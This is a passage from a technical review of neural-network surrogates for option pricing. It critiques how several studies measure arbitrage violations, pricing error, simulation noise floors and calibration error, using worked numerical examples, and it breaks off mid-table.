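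The *mean size* is usually averaged over the violations alone, so a network with one violation gets the same figure as a network with thousands of the same size. Rodriguez Manzi multiplies the rate by the mean size and calls the result expected severity. By that measure, violations of 0.0001 at 30% of points are much less serious than violations of 0.01 at 5% of points, although they are more frequent. The *worst size* matters more when an optimiser uses the prices, because the optimiser will search for the most negative butterfly regardless of the average.

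The dollar price of a butterfly shrinks with the square of the strike spacing h, so a violation of a tenth of a cent with strikes ten cents apart implies a negative density a hundred times larger than the same violation with strikes a dollar apart. Dividing the price by h² gives the negative density, so violations can be compared across strike spacings.

Every test also needs a *tolerance*, a small negative number below which a result counts as a violation, because computers round numbers. Neural-network software normally uses single precision, which keeps about seven digits. For a one-year option at 20% volatility, this rounding can change total variance by about 5 × 10⁻⁹. On a grid with spacing 0.025 in log-strike, estimating the second derivative involves dividing by the spacing squared, which can turn this into an error of 3 × 10⁻⁵. A tolerance of −10⁻¹⁰ would count rounding errors as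 violations wherever total variance is nearly a straight line.

A test on a grid does not rule out arbitrage between its points. The price of a butterfly is a weighted average of the density between its two outer strikes, so a strip of negative density can be offset by a larger amount of positive density next to it. The interpolation example fails with strikes ten cents apart and passes with strikes a dollar apart. When the one-cent ripple is tested with strikes every five dollars, the error is the same at every grid point and cancels out of every butterfly, so the test detects no violation. Passing a grid test does show that there is no static arbitrage among the tested options, which is enough for a user who prices only those.

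### A high violation rate, and what it counted

Rodriguez Manzi's thesis at the University of Buenos Aires reports the highest violation rates of the studies described here. It treats a volatility surface as an image with missing pixels. Each surface has eight maturities, from one month to two years, and 25 strikes from 70 to 130 with the forward at 100. Rodriguez Manzi generated 10,000 such surfaces from the Heston model, trained six networks of similar size on 8,000 of them with 30% of the points hidden, and tested them on 1,000 others. The conventional benchmark was the SVI formula, fitted separately at each maturity. None of the six networks was penalized for arbitrage during training.

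| Method | Error on hidden points (volatility points) | Points flagged for butterfly arbitrage | Expected severity (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.45 | 45.0% | 5.9 |
| U-Net (convolutional, several scales) | 0.48 | 44.9% | 3.8 |
| Convolutional network | 0.49 | 45.1% | 3.8 |
| Fully connected network | 0.57 | 44.3% | 3.7 |
| SVI formula | 0.65 | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Autoencoder, fully connected | 0.70 | 45.0% | 4.4 |
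| Autoencoder, convolutional | 0.72 | 43.2% | 3.2 |

The networks' errors differ by 60%, but the flagged share hardly changes, and the most accurate network has the highest severity. Calendar violations were negligible, as expected with only eight widely spaced maturities.

The 45% butterfly rate is the share of points at which total variance w is not convex in log-strike. The thesis treats this as equivalent to butterfly arbitrage, but the correct no-arbitrage condition is Durrleman's, g ≥ 0, in which the second derivative w″ is only one of several terms. The rate therefore does not show that the density is negative at almost half of all points.

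A smile can be free of butterfly arbitrage without w being convex. Near the forward on a gently sloping smile, g is about 1 + w″/2, so the density becomes negative only when w″ falls below about −2. In the three-strike example with the middle price 0.03 too high, w″ is about −1.7. The thesis's test would flag that point, but the butterfly still costs 0.009, so there is no arbitrage. If the thesis measures violation sizes with its own formula for the second derivative, its average violation is around 0.01, about two hundred times too small to make the density negative near the forward.

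Convexity is not sufficient either. The one-year SVI smile described earlier, an example that Gatheral and Jacquier take from Axel Vogt, is convex everywhere but has a negative density. Where g falls to −0.03, the curvature of w adds 0.052 and the slope term subtracts 0.083. This smile would pass the thesis's test, as would any SVI smile, since all of them are convex. The benchmark's zero in the table therefore follows from the formula's convexity and does not show that the fitted surfaces were free of arbitrage.

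Another warning sign is that the test flags about 8.6% of points on the reference surfaces, which come from the Heston model and so should contain no arbitrage. Rodriguez Manzi attributes this to the grid, but that cannot be the cause, because a convex function has non-negative second differences on any grid. Either total variance in the Heston model is concave in places, which can happen without arbitrage, or the computed values contain numerical noise.

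Numerical noise must account for some of the arbitrage. The thesis computes option prices to a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ and includes surfaces with volatilities near 10%. At that volatility, the Black-Scholes price of a one-month call struck at 130 is around 10⁻²¹. The computed price there is almost entirely integration error, and so is the volatility derived from it. Networks trained on these values would learn the noise as if it were part of the smile.

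The test may also explain why the flagged share stays near 45% for every network. Where total variance is nearly straight, the sign of its second difference depends on the network's error, and an error that is equally likely to bend up or down would produce violations at half of such points. A more accurate network has smaller bends, but not fewer of them. The 45% figure therefore shows that the networks fail to reproduce the curvature of the smile, but not how many points have a negative density. Computing g on the same surfaces would give that number.

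Rodriguez Manzi repeated the experiment on 3,900 surfaces of options on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, using 487 surfaces from 2024 and 2025 for testing. Networks trained only on this data had 42% to 45% of points flagged. Training first on Heston surfaces reduced the share to 33% for the convolutional network and 35% for the U-Net, but only to 42% for the Transformer. Calendar violations were more common than on Heston surfaces, reaching 3.1% for the U-Net. The SVI benchmark had 2.1% of points flagged, which Rodriguez Manzi again attributes to the grid. These violations are more likely to be numerical, because a convex formula cannot produce them on any grid.

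### Two studies that report almost no arbitrage

Brini, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) report a much more favourable result in *Empirical Models of the Time Evolution of SPX Option Prices*. They found that a network fitted to market prices gave arbitrage-free prices although they did not impose no-arbitrage conditions in training. The network has two hidden layers of just four units each and predicts the price directly. They used about 7.4 million daily prices of S&P 500 put options from 1996 to 2022, with one to 18 months to expiry. They trained on either the latest three years or all earlier data, and tested on the following six months.

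The network's small size makes this plausible. It uses rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so its price as a function of strike is a series of connected straight lines. Two layers of four units can produce at most 25 such lines, unless the Black-Scholes price is also an input, as it is in one version. Butterfly arbitrage can occur only where the slope decreases from one line to the next, so with so few lines there are few places for it.

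Because of the same piecewise-linear structure, prices can pass the butterfly test and still be unrealistic. A butterfly whose strikes all lie on one straight segment costs exactly zero. This is not a violation, but it implies that the asset has no chance of ending between two kinks, and a local volatility model built on such prices would have infinite volatility there. Brini and colleagues also trained separate networks for puts with strikes below the index and for those with strikes at or above it. Nothing makes the two networks agree where they meet, and checking each one separately cannot reveal a jump between them, so a desk that used both would need to test the butterflies that straddle the current index level.

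For interest-rate options, *A Geometry-Aware Residual Correction of Hagan's SABR Implied Volatility Formula* (Reghai, Tarsissi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the usual approximate formula for SABR and trains a network to multiply it by a correction factor. The training data consist of 187,000 simulated volatilities from 17,000 parameter sets, each with 11 strikes and 100,000 paths. On test data the typical error was 0.32 volatility points. The training prices can lose the convexity in strike that shared paths provide, because the simulation reduces noise by subtracting a simulated Black-Scholes price from each simulated SABR price and adding back the exact Black-Scholes price.

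Reghai and colleagues tested the trained network for arbitrage at ten maturities from three months to ten years, with strikes from 0.5 to 1.7 times the forward. They found no calendar violation, and no butterfly violation in the interior of the strike grid. The smallest rate of increase in total variance was only 0.000035 a year.

This test used a single parameter set, and its initial volatility of 0.03 is below the training values, which run from 0.08 to 0.35 across all maturities. This low volatility also makes many of the butterfly checks nearly uninformative. At three months, the approximate formula gives a volatility of about 5% for a strike 20% below the forward. That strike is almost nine standard deviations away, so a butterfly there is worth effectively zero. The training data include maturities as short as one week, where the volatility of volatility is highest, but the test starts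 at three months.

A different choice of parameters would not fully solve the calendar problem, because the training ranges change with maturity. The volatility of volatility runs from 0.70 to 1.00 for options of two to six months but from 0.12 to 0.22 for those of seven to ten years. Any calendar test that keeps the parameters fixed from three months to ten years must therefore use the network outside its training domain at some maturities.

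## Price error and the limit set by simulated training data

Whether a network's prices allow arbitrage depends on how its errors change from one strike to the next. The size of the errors also matters, because a bank uses the prices to book profits and quote to customers, and compares them with market prices. The largest error a bank can accept depends on the unit of measurement, the market's bid-ask spread and the accuracy of the reference pricer.

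### Cents and volatility points

The same error can look negligible in cents and serious in volatility points, or the reverse. The table shows three calls with a forward of 100, a volatility of 20% and zero interest rates.

| Call | Price | Value of one volatility point | Effect on volatility of a price one cent too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, strike 100 | $2.30 | 11.5 cents | 0.09 points |
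| One month, strike 115 | $0.016 | 0.7 cents | 1.3 points |
| Two years, strike 100 | $11.25 | 56 cents | 0.02 points |

Amiriyan and Boutaib (2026), in *Asymptotically-Informed Neural Networks for Black-Scholes Implied Volatility Computation*, explain the pattern. At a fixed strike, the option price is an S-shaped function of total volatility, σ√T. The curve is nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle, where its slope is about 0.4 times the asset price for any strike. On the flat parts, a small change in price corresponds to a large change in volatility. Short-dated options with strikes far from the forward price are on the lower flat part, and options with extremely long maturities are on the upper one.

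Whether to measure error in price or in volatility depends on the purpose. An error of a quarter of a volatility point is worth about $140,000 on a million of the two-year calls in the table, but about $1,600 on a million of the one-month calls struck at 115. Calibration usually compares volatilities, so the two errors count equally unless they are weighted differently.

The bid-ask spread gives a natural tolerance for a surrogate's pricing error. Horvath and colleagues put the spread at about 0.2 volatility points for the most liquid options with less than a year to run, and Rensi and colleagues put it at about 0.25 for the most liquid euro caps and floors. A price that should be halfway between bid and ask stays between them only if its error is less than half the spread, or 0.1 to 0.125 points in these cases. Spreads are wider on less liquid options, so a single tolerance for the whole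 surface would be too strict in some places or too loose in others.

Many contracts have no quotes, so the network's prices can only be checked against the reference pricer. Horvath and colleagues asked that the network's error be no larger than that of the simulation it replaces. A plain simulation with 60,000 paths, the number they used, has a standard error of about 1.4 cents, or 0.12 volatility points, on the one-month call struck at 100. Their simulation should have a smaller error because it uses variance reduction.

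### What an average leaves out

Horvath and colleagues' surrogate has a mean relative error under 0.5%. At a volatility of 20%, that is less than 0.1 volatility points, which is inside the spread. The worst-case error is about 25%, or 5 points, which is 25 times the spread.

A few large errors account for most of the mean squared error of Rensi and colleagues' SABR surrogate on its training data. The root-mean-square error was 0.25 volatility points on test data and 0.28 on training data. On the training data, 1% of the errors exceeded one volatility point and 0.26% exceeded five. Those 0.26% contribute at least 0.0026 × 5², or 0.065, to a mean squared error of 0.28², or 0.078. Excluding the errors between one and five points as well leaves a root-mean-square error of at most about 0.1 points for the other 99%. The typical error is therefore much smaller than 0.28 points, and the largest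 0.26% are about 18 times that figure or more.

If the 0.26% holds across the whole training set of more than 200 million examples, over half a million are off by more than five points. Some of these errors would never matter in practice, because the random parameter sets include combinations with volatilities of up to 400%. Rensi and colleagues found the largest errors at short maturities and extreme strikes, where the simulated volatilities are also least accurate, so part of the measured error comes from the simulation.

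Other studies report only averages. Liu, Jiang and Zhang (2025), in *Stochastic Volatility Model with Sticky Drawdown and Drawup Processes*, trained a network on a pricing equation and compared it with 60,000-path simulations at 1,219 random parameter sets. The average error was 0.027 in price, or 0.36%. The percentage is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the prices, so the average option cost about 7.60. An error of 0.027 on an option worth 0.10 would be 27% of its price but would barely affect the 0.36%. They give no maximum error, yet conclude that the network's pricing accuracy "guarantees" its accuracy in calibration. The benchmark is also noisy. A plain simulation with 60,000 paths has a standard error of about 0.045 for an at-the-money option worth 7.60, which is more than the reported average error.

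### What the universal approximation theorem guarantees

Papers on surrogates often justify the method with the universal approximation theorem. Horvath and colleagues quote a version by Hornik, Stinchcombe and White. In this version, for any function with a finite average size and any tolerance, some neural network has an average error below that tolerance. The averages can use any finite weighting of the inputs.

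The theorem does not specify how large the network must be or guarantee that training will find its weights. This version also limits only the average error, so a network that is wrong by five volatility points on a millionth of the training domain, and exact elsewhere, has an average error of just 0.000005 points. Other versions guarantee a small error at every point of a bounded region if the function is continuous, but they too establish only that a suitable network exists.

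As Horvath and colleagues state it, the theorem requires only that the activation function, the usually nonlinear function applied in each layer, be continuous and not constant. A linear function meets both requirements, but a network that uses one can produce only linear functions. The correct condition for a continuous activation function is that it not be a polynomial, and the one they use meets this condition.

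They also quote two results about size. One, by Barron, concerns networks with a single hidden layer of n nodes, trained on N examples with d inputs. The expected squared error is at most of the order of

C²/n + (n·d/N)·ln N,

where C measures how rapidly the target function varies. The first term falls as the network grows, and the second rises because a larger network needs more data. At the best choice of n, the bound on the root-mean-square error shrinks roughly with the fourth root of N, so halving it takes about 16 times as many examples. Real networks may do better than this bound. It gives no figure for a particular surrogate unless C and the omitted constants are known, and it is again about an average. The other result, by Eldan and Shamir, shows that depth can matter a great deal. They found a function that a small three-layer network can express but a two-layer network can approximate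 well only if its width grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

In practice, accuracy stops improving at some network size. Rensi and colleagues found that extra layers or nodes had little or no effect. Amiriyan and Boutaib cite earlier work on computing implied volatility in which larger networks sometimes did worse on new inputs. This plateau, which the theorem cannot explain, may come from the training procedure, too few examples or errors in the training prices.

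### Four sources of error in a GJR-GARCH surrogate

Van den Berg tries to separate these causes in a surrogate for the GJR-GARCH model. In this model, the variance of the next return depends on the current variance and the size of the latest shock, and shocks that lower the price raise the variance more. The shocks come from a skewed Student-t distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. The model's persistence, κ, is the average fraction of a rise in variance that remains one step later. At a persistence of 0.95, half of the rise is gone after 13 or 14 steps.

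GJR-GARCH has no formula for option prices. The network takes six parameters and a maturity and returns the probability distribution of the asset's return, from which option prices can be calculated. Van den Berg simulated 131,072 parameter sets for training and another 32,768 for testing, with ten million paths of up to 1,000 steps for each parameter set. The error is the root-mean-square difference between the network's cumulative distribution (the probability that the return is at most x) and the simulated one, over 512 probability levels from 0.1% to 99.9%.

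Van den Berg splits the squared test error into four parts, which are assumed to be roughly independent:

| Source of error | What controls it | Evidence from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Paths per parameter set | 1.29 × 10⁻⁴ at ten million paths (the "noise floor") |
| Network capacity | Size and shape of the network | Little gain beyond about 200,000 weights |
| Coverage of the parameter space | Number and placement of parameter sets | Test error of 5.5 times the floor with about 1,000 sets, 1.07 times with all 131,072 |
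| Optimiser jitter | Learning rate and batch size at the end of training | 4.5 times the floor with a constant high learning rate, 1.11 to 1.16 times with a falling one |

The jitter occurs because each training step uses a small random batch of examples, so the weights keep moving around the best fit instead of settling on it. A smaller learning rate (the size of each step) or a larger batch reduces the movement.

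This split helps in deciding what to improve, but the study does not fully test it. Van den Berg measures capacity error as whatever remains after accounting for the other three sources. The four parts therefore add up to the test error by definition, so their sum is not evidence that the split is correct.

### The noise floor

The noise floor follows from the variance of a proportion. Suppose the true probability that the return is at most x is q. A simulation estimates q by the fraction of its N paths that end at or below x. Each path does so with probability q, so the fraction has variance

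q(1 − q)/N.

Averaging over all values of q between 0 and 1 gives

(1/N) · ∫ q(1 − q) dq = (1/N) · (1/2 − 1/3) = 1/(6N).

The root-mean-square error of the simulated distribution is therefore √(1/(6N)) for N paths, whatever the shape of the distribution, or 1.29 × 10⁻⁴ for ten million paths. Van den Berg compares the simulated and true distributions at the simulated quantiles, where the simulated probability is fixed and the true one varies, but the variance is almost the same.

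The best network had a test error of 1.38 × 10⁻⁴, or 1.07 times the floor. Most of the improvement from adding training cases came in the first 10,000 or so. Training error rose from 0.60 times the floor with about 1,000 cases to 0.98 times with the full set. A training error below the floor means the network was partly fitting the noise in its training data, which it did most when data were scarce. Sobol sampling, which spreads the parameter sets evenly, cut the test error by up to about 10% compared with random sampling at 1,000 cases, but made no difference with the full set.

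The errors were largest at high persistence, where the distribution changes fastest with the parameters, and at maturities of one to three steps, where the return is the sum of only a few shocks prone to extreme values. At high persistence, the average error in the worst group of cases was about 1.7 times the floor, and the 99th percentile was four to six times the floor. Van den Berg found that the excess error was concentrated in a small fraction of cases and was a smooth, systematic misfit, so simulating more paths would not by itself remove it.

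Changing the network's inputs helped more. In a test with a smaller network, adding log(1.01 − κ), which stretches the region of high persistence, cut the average error from 3.3 to 1.55 times the floor. Adding markers for the shortest maturities reduced it further, to 1.50. The training data include persistence only up to 0.95, but estimates from daily share-index returns are often higher.

### What the floor limits

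A neural-network surrogate can be closer to the truth than its training data, because it can average out noise across neighbouring examples. For instance, if the true relation is a straight line, a line fitted to 100 noisy points has a root-mean-square error of about 14% of the noise in each point. Van den Berg wrongly writes that no surrogate can be closer to the truth than its training data, but acknowledges later in the same paper that the fitted surface is more accurate than the noisy points it passes through.

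The floor limits the measured test error because the test data come from separate simulations with their own noise. Even a perfect surrogate would show an error at about the floor. This noise is independent of the surrogate's own error, so their squares add, and the surrogate's own error is the square root of the difference between the squared test error and the squared floor. With the figures above, that is √(1.38² − 1.29²) × 10⁻⁴, or about 0.5 × 10⁻⁴.

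That estimate is too favourable. Van den Berg subtracted the average return from each simulation, which removes part of the random error, so the simulated returns have less noise than the simple formula implies. This lowers the floor to about 0.95 × 10⁻⁴, so the test error is 1.45 times the floor instead of 1.07. The surrogate's own error is then about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. These figures are approximate, because the test error of 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ is an average of errors rather than of squared errors. They suggest that the surrogate is about as accurate as a new simulation with ten million paths, which is a good result but does not show that the surrogate has reached a limit.

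The distinction affects how to allocate simulation paths. Van den Berg's rule is to use at least 1/(6ε²) paths for each parameter set to reach an accuracy of ε, which is about 17 million paths for ε = 10⁻⁴. If the network averages out noise, more parameter sets with fewer paths each may give the same accuracy with less computation. Noise in the test data hides the error that the test is meant to measure, so it makes sense to simulate fewer test cases with many more paths each.

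Rensi and colleagues provide evidence that networks filter noise. Their training data have four times as many parameter sets for short maturities, where the simulated volatilities are noisiest. When they recomputed the simulated volatilities with four times as many paths as in training, the network's measured errors fell, so its output was closer to the more precise simulation than to the original. They also cite a study by Jeon, Park and Huh in which large training sets let networks filter out random simulation errors but not the systematic errors of an equation solver.

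Random errors in price can become systematic errors in volatility. For the one-month call struck at 115, a price one cent too high gives a volatility of 21.3%, and a price one cent too low gives 17.9%. If the two errors are equally likely, the average volatility is 19.6% instead of 20%. A network trained on many such volatilities would learn the lower figure, even with more examples.

### From errors in probability to errors in price

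The results for GJR-GARCH are errors in probability, while a bank needs errors in price. Van den Berg links the two with a bound. With zero interest rates, a call price is

C(K) = F · ∫ eˣ · (1 − G(x)) dx, over all x above ln(K/F),

where G is the cumulative distribution of the return x. Two distributions G₁ and G₂ therefore give call prices that differ by at most F · ∫ eˣ · |G₁(x) − G₂(x)| dx. Van den Berg concludes that the price error is at most a constant times the error in probability.

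That constant can be infinite. If we know only that the two distributions differ by at most ε at every x, the bound is ε·F times the integral of eˣ, which grows without limit as x increases. The constant is then finite only if returns have an upper limit. In the GJR-GARCH model they do not, and the average future price is itself infinite, because the probability of a very large Student-t return falls as a power of its size while the asset price grows exponentially with the return. The simulation avoids this by drawing its shocks from a table that leaves out the most extreme millionth of the distribution at each end, so the reference prices depend on where the table stops.

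The constant is finite for puts because the integral covers only returns below ln(K/F), where eˣ integrates to K/F. The price error is therefore at most K·ε. If the two distributions have the same forward, put-call parity gives calls the same bound. Van den Berg's method shifts each predicted distribution to match the required forward, but the size of the shift depends on the average of eˣ, and so on the upper tail. An error there can move the whole distribution and change the price of every option.

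Price errors are small when the tails contribute little error. For a one-month put struck at 100 with a volatility of 20%, nearly all the relevant outcomes are between 80 and 100. A probability error of 10⁻⁴ throughout that $20 range changes the price by at most 0.2 cents, or about 0.02 volatility points. An error six times the floor, the 99th percentile in the worst region, changes it by up to 1.5 cents, or 0.13 points, slightly more than half the spread on the most liquid options.

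Prices are less reliable for options far from the forward, because the error measure ignores the top and bottom 0.1% of outcomes. If returns were normal, with a forward of 100, a one-month maturity and a volatility of 20%, the top 0.1% would begin at about 119. The price of a call struck at 120 would then depend entirely on outcomes excluded from the error measure. The network also represents the distribution as a mixture of normal distributions, whose tails are thinner than those of the model it approximates. Van den Berg found that the error rises at the outermost probabilities for this reason. The price errors are small in cents, but for these options small price errors become large volatility errors.

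### Average accuracy and worst-case bounds

Van den Berg also estimates the largest error a user would meet in M separate pricing cases. If the errors were independent draws from a normal distribution, it would be about √(2 ln M) standard deviations. For a million cases, this is 5.3 standard deviations, or 8 × 10⁻⁴ at ten million paths.

The formula describes simulation noise, which changes with each new simulation, whereas a trained network makes the same error every time it receives the same input. The estimate also leaves out the systematic misfit at high persistence, where the 99th percentile of the average error across the distribution reaches 7.7 × 10⁻⁴. The study does not report maximum errors, so it does not show how large the errors become within the worst 1% of its 1.9 million test curves, which is 19,000 curves.

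If a bank tests a surrogate on n randomly chosen cases and no pricing error exceeds a set tolerance, it can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3/n of all such cases would have an error above it. With 32,768 cases, this is about one in 11,000. The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test cases, so it does not cover calibration, where an optimiser moves towards whichever parameters appear to fit the market best.

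Bounding the error at every input also requires a limit on how fast the error can change between tested points. The error at any input is then at most the error at the nearest tested point plus the distance to that point times the maximum rate of change. Keeping that distance small requires many test points. In six dimensions, 32,768 test cases amount to fewer than six values per parameter, and a grid of ten values for each of the six parameters and the maturity would need ten million cases.

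The error at particular inputs is much easier to check. Rensi and colleagues took the parameters fitted to three market smiles and simulated the exact model with about 17 million paths, which reduced the simulation error to between 0.01 and 0.02 volatility points at 10 and 30 years. The network was off by as much as 0.22 points, at 30 years. Its volatility was below the simulated one at 25 of the 26 strikes at these two maturities and equal to it at the other. These errors are within the full bid-ask spread of about 0.25 points on the most liquid options, but they do not cancel across strikes, so the network would undervalue a portfolio of options bought at these maturities.

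## Calibration error

A surrogate can price options well at given parameters and still give a bank the wrong parameters in calibration. The error may come from the model, the network or the optimiser's search.

### Three errors in one fit

*Model error* is the gap between market prices and the reference pricer's prices at the best possible parameters. *Surrogate error* is the difference between the network's prices and the reference pricer's prices at the same parameters. *Optimiser error* arises when the search stops before reaching the network's best fit, for instance at a local minimum, where the fit is better than at nearby parameters but not the best overall.

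The optimiser sees only the distance between the network's volatilities and the quotes. Let M(θ) be the reference pricer's volatilities at parameters θ, N(θ) the network's, and θ̂ the fitted parameters. Then

M(θ̂) − market = [M(θ̂) − N(θ̂)] + [N(θ̂) − market].

The optimiser minimised the second bracket. The first bracket is the surrogate error at the fitted parameters θ̂, and measuring it takes one run of the reference pricer. Calibrating with the reference pricer would take hundreds of runs.

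The second bracket still mixes model error with optimiser error. Repeating the search from many starting points, or with a different method, helps to separate them, because any improvement in fit must come from reducing optimiser error. Continuing the search from θ̂ for a few steps with the reference pricer then shows how much the surrogate worsened the fit. The remaining gap is model error, provided this last search has converged.

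Suppose that the network's root-mean-square error over the quoted options is at most δ at every parameter set, and that the optimiser finds the parameters θ̂ at which the network fits the market best. At θ̂, the reference pricer fits at most δ worse than the network. The network fits at least as well at θ̂ as at the reference pricer's own best parameters, where it fits at most δ worse than the reference pricer. Using the surrogate therefore worsens the fit by at most 2δ, but θ̂ can still be far from the right parameters.

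Rensi and colleagues published data for this kind of check on euro caps and floors quoted on 30 August 2024. They fitted SABR to each market smile twice, once with their network and once with the usual approximate formula, then simulated the exact model at both sets of parameters. The table gives root-mean-square differences, in volatility points, over the 13 strikes of the 30-year smile, calculated from their published volatilities.

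| Pricer used in the fit | Pricer against market | Pricer against exact model | Exact model against market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Approximate formula | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

The formula fits better than the network on the error measure the optimiser uses. But at the lowest strike, −1.5%, the market volatility is 23.03% and the formula gives 23.07%, while the exact model with the same parameters gives 20.44%. The formula's fitted parameters compensate for its own error. They also differ from the network's. The formula gives a β of 0.33 and an initial volatility of 0.0172, while the network gives 0.05 and 0.0077.

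Optimiser error is probably small, because Rensi and colleagues ran a local search from each of 300 random starting points and kept the best result. However, 0.05 is the lowest β in the network's training domain, so the search may have stopped at that limit. Part of the remaining 0.15 points may therefore come from the limit rather than from SABR.

### A network inside the optimiser

The surrogates described so far use the *forward design*, in which a network trained on the reference pricer's output maps parameters to prices or volatilities. An optimiser then searches for the parameters that match the quotes.

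Horvath and colleagues first tested the whole procedure on surfaces simulated from the model itself. This removes model error, because some set of the model's parameters produced each surface. For rough Bergomi with 11 parameters, 99% of the fits had an error below one volatility point. Their printed formula for this error adds the squared differences over all 88 grid points without dividing by 88. If they computed it that way, an error of one point is about 0.11 points per option. The formula also compares the target surface with the network's volatilities at the fitted parameters, so it leaves out the surrogate error there.

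They then fitted a version with eight parameters to S&P 500 options from January 2010 to March 2019, using five maturities from one month to a year and nine strikes from 85% to 125% of the index. As a benchmark, they calibrated the same model by direct simulation. The two fitting errors usually differed by less than 0.2 volatility points.

With the same network, Differential Evolution, which improves a population of candidate parameter sets without using derivatives, fitted visibly better than Levenberg-Marquardt. Horvath and colleagues suggest that the network's derivatives may not be precise enough. That cannot be the whole explanation, because both methods were minimising the distance between the network's output and the quotes, and the network's derivatives are exact for that purpose. Even with exact derivatives, a local minimum or a nearly flat region would stop Levenberg-Marquardt early.

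On some days the network fitted the market better than direct simulation did. Horvath and colleagues attribute this to the simulation's derivatives, which they had to estimate by changing each parameter slightly. The optimiser may also have settled on parameters where the network's errors happened to bring its prices closer to the market quotes, as the SABR formula's errors did. Repricing the options by simulation at the network's fitted parameters would distinguish the two explanations. The study plots the history of those parameters, with H mostly between 0.1 and 0.15, but not of the parameters fitted by direct simulation, so it compares only the quality of fit.

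### A network in place of the optimiser

In the *inverse design*, the network maps market data directly to parameters, as Hernandez's did. The developer trains the network on the same artificial examples, but with the surface as the input and the parameters as the target. Calibration then takes a single pass through the network.

A network that maps quotes directly to model parameters avoids the failures of an optimiser's search, but it does not compare the model's prices with the quotes. It returns parameters for any surface, including one that the model cannot produce, so the model error stays hidden until someone prices the options at those parameters. The input grid is usually fixed too, so missing quotes have to be filled in first.

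Itkin (2019), in *Deep learning calibration of option pricing models*, argued that the optimisation step is unnecessary and looked into why inverse networks had been hard to train. The test case was Black-Scholes, where the only parameter to find is volatility. Training a network to predict volatility from the option price and contract terms was unstable, and the results were poor even on the training data.

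The cause is the slope of the function that the network has to learn. Vega is the derivative of price with respect to volatility, so the derivative of volatility with respect to price is

∂σ/∂C = 1/vega.

Vega is close to zero when the strike is far from the forward, especially at short maturities. For a one-month call at a volatility of 20% and a forward of 100, one cent of price corresponds to about 0.09 volatility points at strike 100 but about 12 at strike 120. A network that maps price to implied volatility must therefore reproduce a function whose slope differs more than a hundredfold between these two strikes. Training adjusts the network's weights in proportion to the gradient of the error, so the very large gradients from steep regions move the weights too far.

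Itkin made two main changes. The first was gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a set size. The second replaced the output σ with

N( ln(S/K) / (σ√T) ),

where N is the cumulative normal distribution. This quantity always lies between 0 and 1, and a formula recovers σ from it. With these changes the training converged, and the mean squared error of the new output was about 0.00015, both on the training data and on new examples.

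The second change moves the difficulty to strikes near the asset price, where volatility is easiest to find by ordinary methods. When the strike equals the asset price, the logarithm is zero and the new output is ½ at every volatility, so σ cannot be recovered. Recovered volatilities are also unreliable at nearby strikes. A mean squared error of 0.00015 means a typical error of about 0.012 in the output. For a one-year option at 20% volatility, that shifts the recovered volatility by about one percentage point if the strike is 20% above the asset price, but by about 12 points if the strike is 1% away.

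Itkin's network also handles one option at a time. It estimates volatility from each quote, and the estimates are then combined in a weighted average. Itkin gives the same formula for models with any number of parameters, but a single price cannot determine the five parameters of the Heston model, so the network would have no unique answer to learn.

Later inverse networks take a whole surface of implied volatilities as input. Ordinary numerical methods have then already converted prices into volatilities, and one over vega no longer enters the network's task. A more general form of the problem remains. Let J be the table of derivatives of each quoted volatility with respect to each parameter. A small change e in the surface moves the best-fitting parameters by about

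(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀe.

With one option, one parameter and a price in place of the volatility, J is vega and the expression is e/vega. If there are several parameters, the factor multiplying e becomes very large whenever two parameters change the surface in nearly the same way. In the inverse design, this factor is the slope that the network has to learn. In the forward design, the surrogate's errors replace e, with the sign reversed, and the same factor magnifies them into parameter errors.

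### Different parameters, nearly the same smile

In the Heston model, raising both the speed of mean reversion κ and the volatility of volatility ν can leave the smile almost unchanged, because a higher ν makes variance more uncertain and a higher κ pulls it back to its long-run level sooner.

Suppose that variance starts at its long-run level of 0.04, a volatility of 20%, and that its correlation ρ with the asset is −0.7. For small ν, the slope of implied volatility against log-strike at the forward is approximately

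(ρν / 0.4) · (1/(κT)) · [1 − (1 − e^(−κT))/(κT)],

where 0.4 is twice the volatility. The curvature of the smile depends mainly on how uncertain the average variance up to expiry is. The table compares two parameter sets.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reversion κ | 1 | 3 |
| Volatility of volatility ν | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Rise in one-year volatility for a strike 10% below the forward | 2.6 points | 2.6 points |
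| Standard deviation of average variance over the year | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| Rise in one-month volatility for a strike 5% below the forward | 1.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Standard deviation, one year ahead, of expected variance for the following year | 0.033 | 0.017 |

Sets A and B both fit the one-year smile and are hard to distinguish from one-year quotes, because they give nearly the same slope and uncertainty of average variance. But set A gives about twice the value that set B does for an option that expires in a year and pays according to how far the variance then expected for the following year exceeds 0.04. Variance one year ahead has a standard deviation of about 0.053 under both sets, but 63% of any departure from 0.04 carries over into the next year's average under A, compared with only 32% under B.

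The training data for an inverse network on one-year smiles would include examples with nearly identical inputs but different targets. Minimising the squared error makes the network return roughly the average of those targets, such as κ = 2 and ν = 0.53. These parameters also reprice the smile well, so they would pass a repricing check even if the true κ were 1 or 3.

One-month quotes would distinguish the two parameter sets, because the volatilities they give at a strike 5% below the forward differ by 0.9 points. But surrogates tend to be least accurate at short maturities, and an error of a few tenths of a point there would move κ and ν substantially. A good fit is therefore not enough for pricing contracts that depend on future volatility. A more direct test is to change the quotes by amounts within the bid-ask spread, refit, and see how far the parameters and the exotic price move.

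### Small parameter errors, large repricing errors

Parameters that are nearly right on average can also give a badly wrong surface. *Shapley-based Structural Analysis of Neural Calibration for Stochastic Volatility Models* trained inverse networks on artificial surfaces and measured the errors in both the parameters and the surfaces. For rough Heston with short maturities, it used 10,000 surfaces and kept a fifth for testing. Each surface has ten maturities from 0.02 to 0.5 years and 11 strikes from 0.5 to 1.5 times the asset price. The highway networks in the table have gates that let part of each layer's input pass through unchanged, which makes deep networks easier to train.

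| Network | Weights | Average parameter error | Mean repricing error (volatility points) | Median repricing error (volatility points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 1 layer | 1,878 | 0.0032 | 1.20 | 0.15 |
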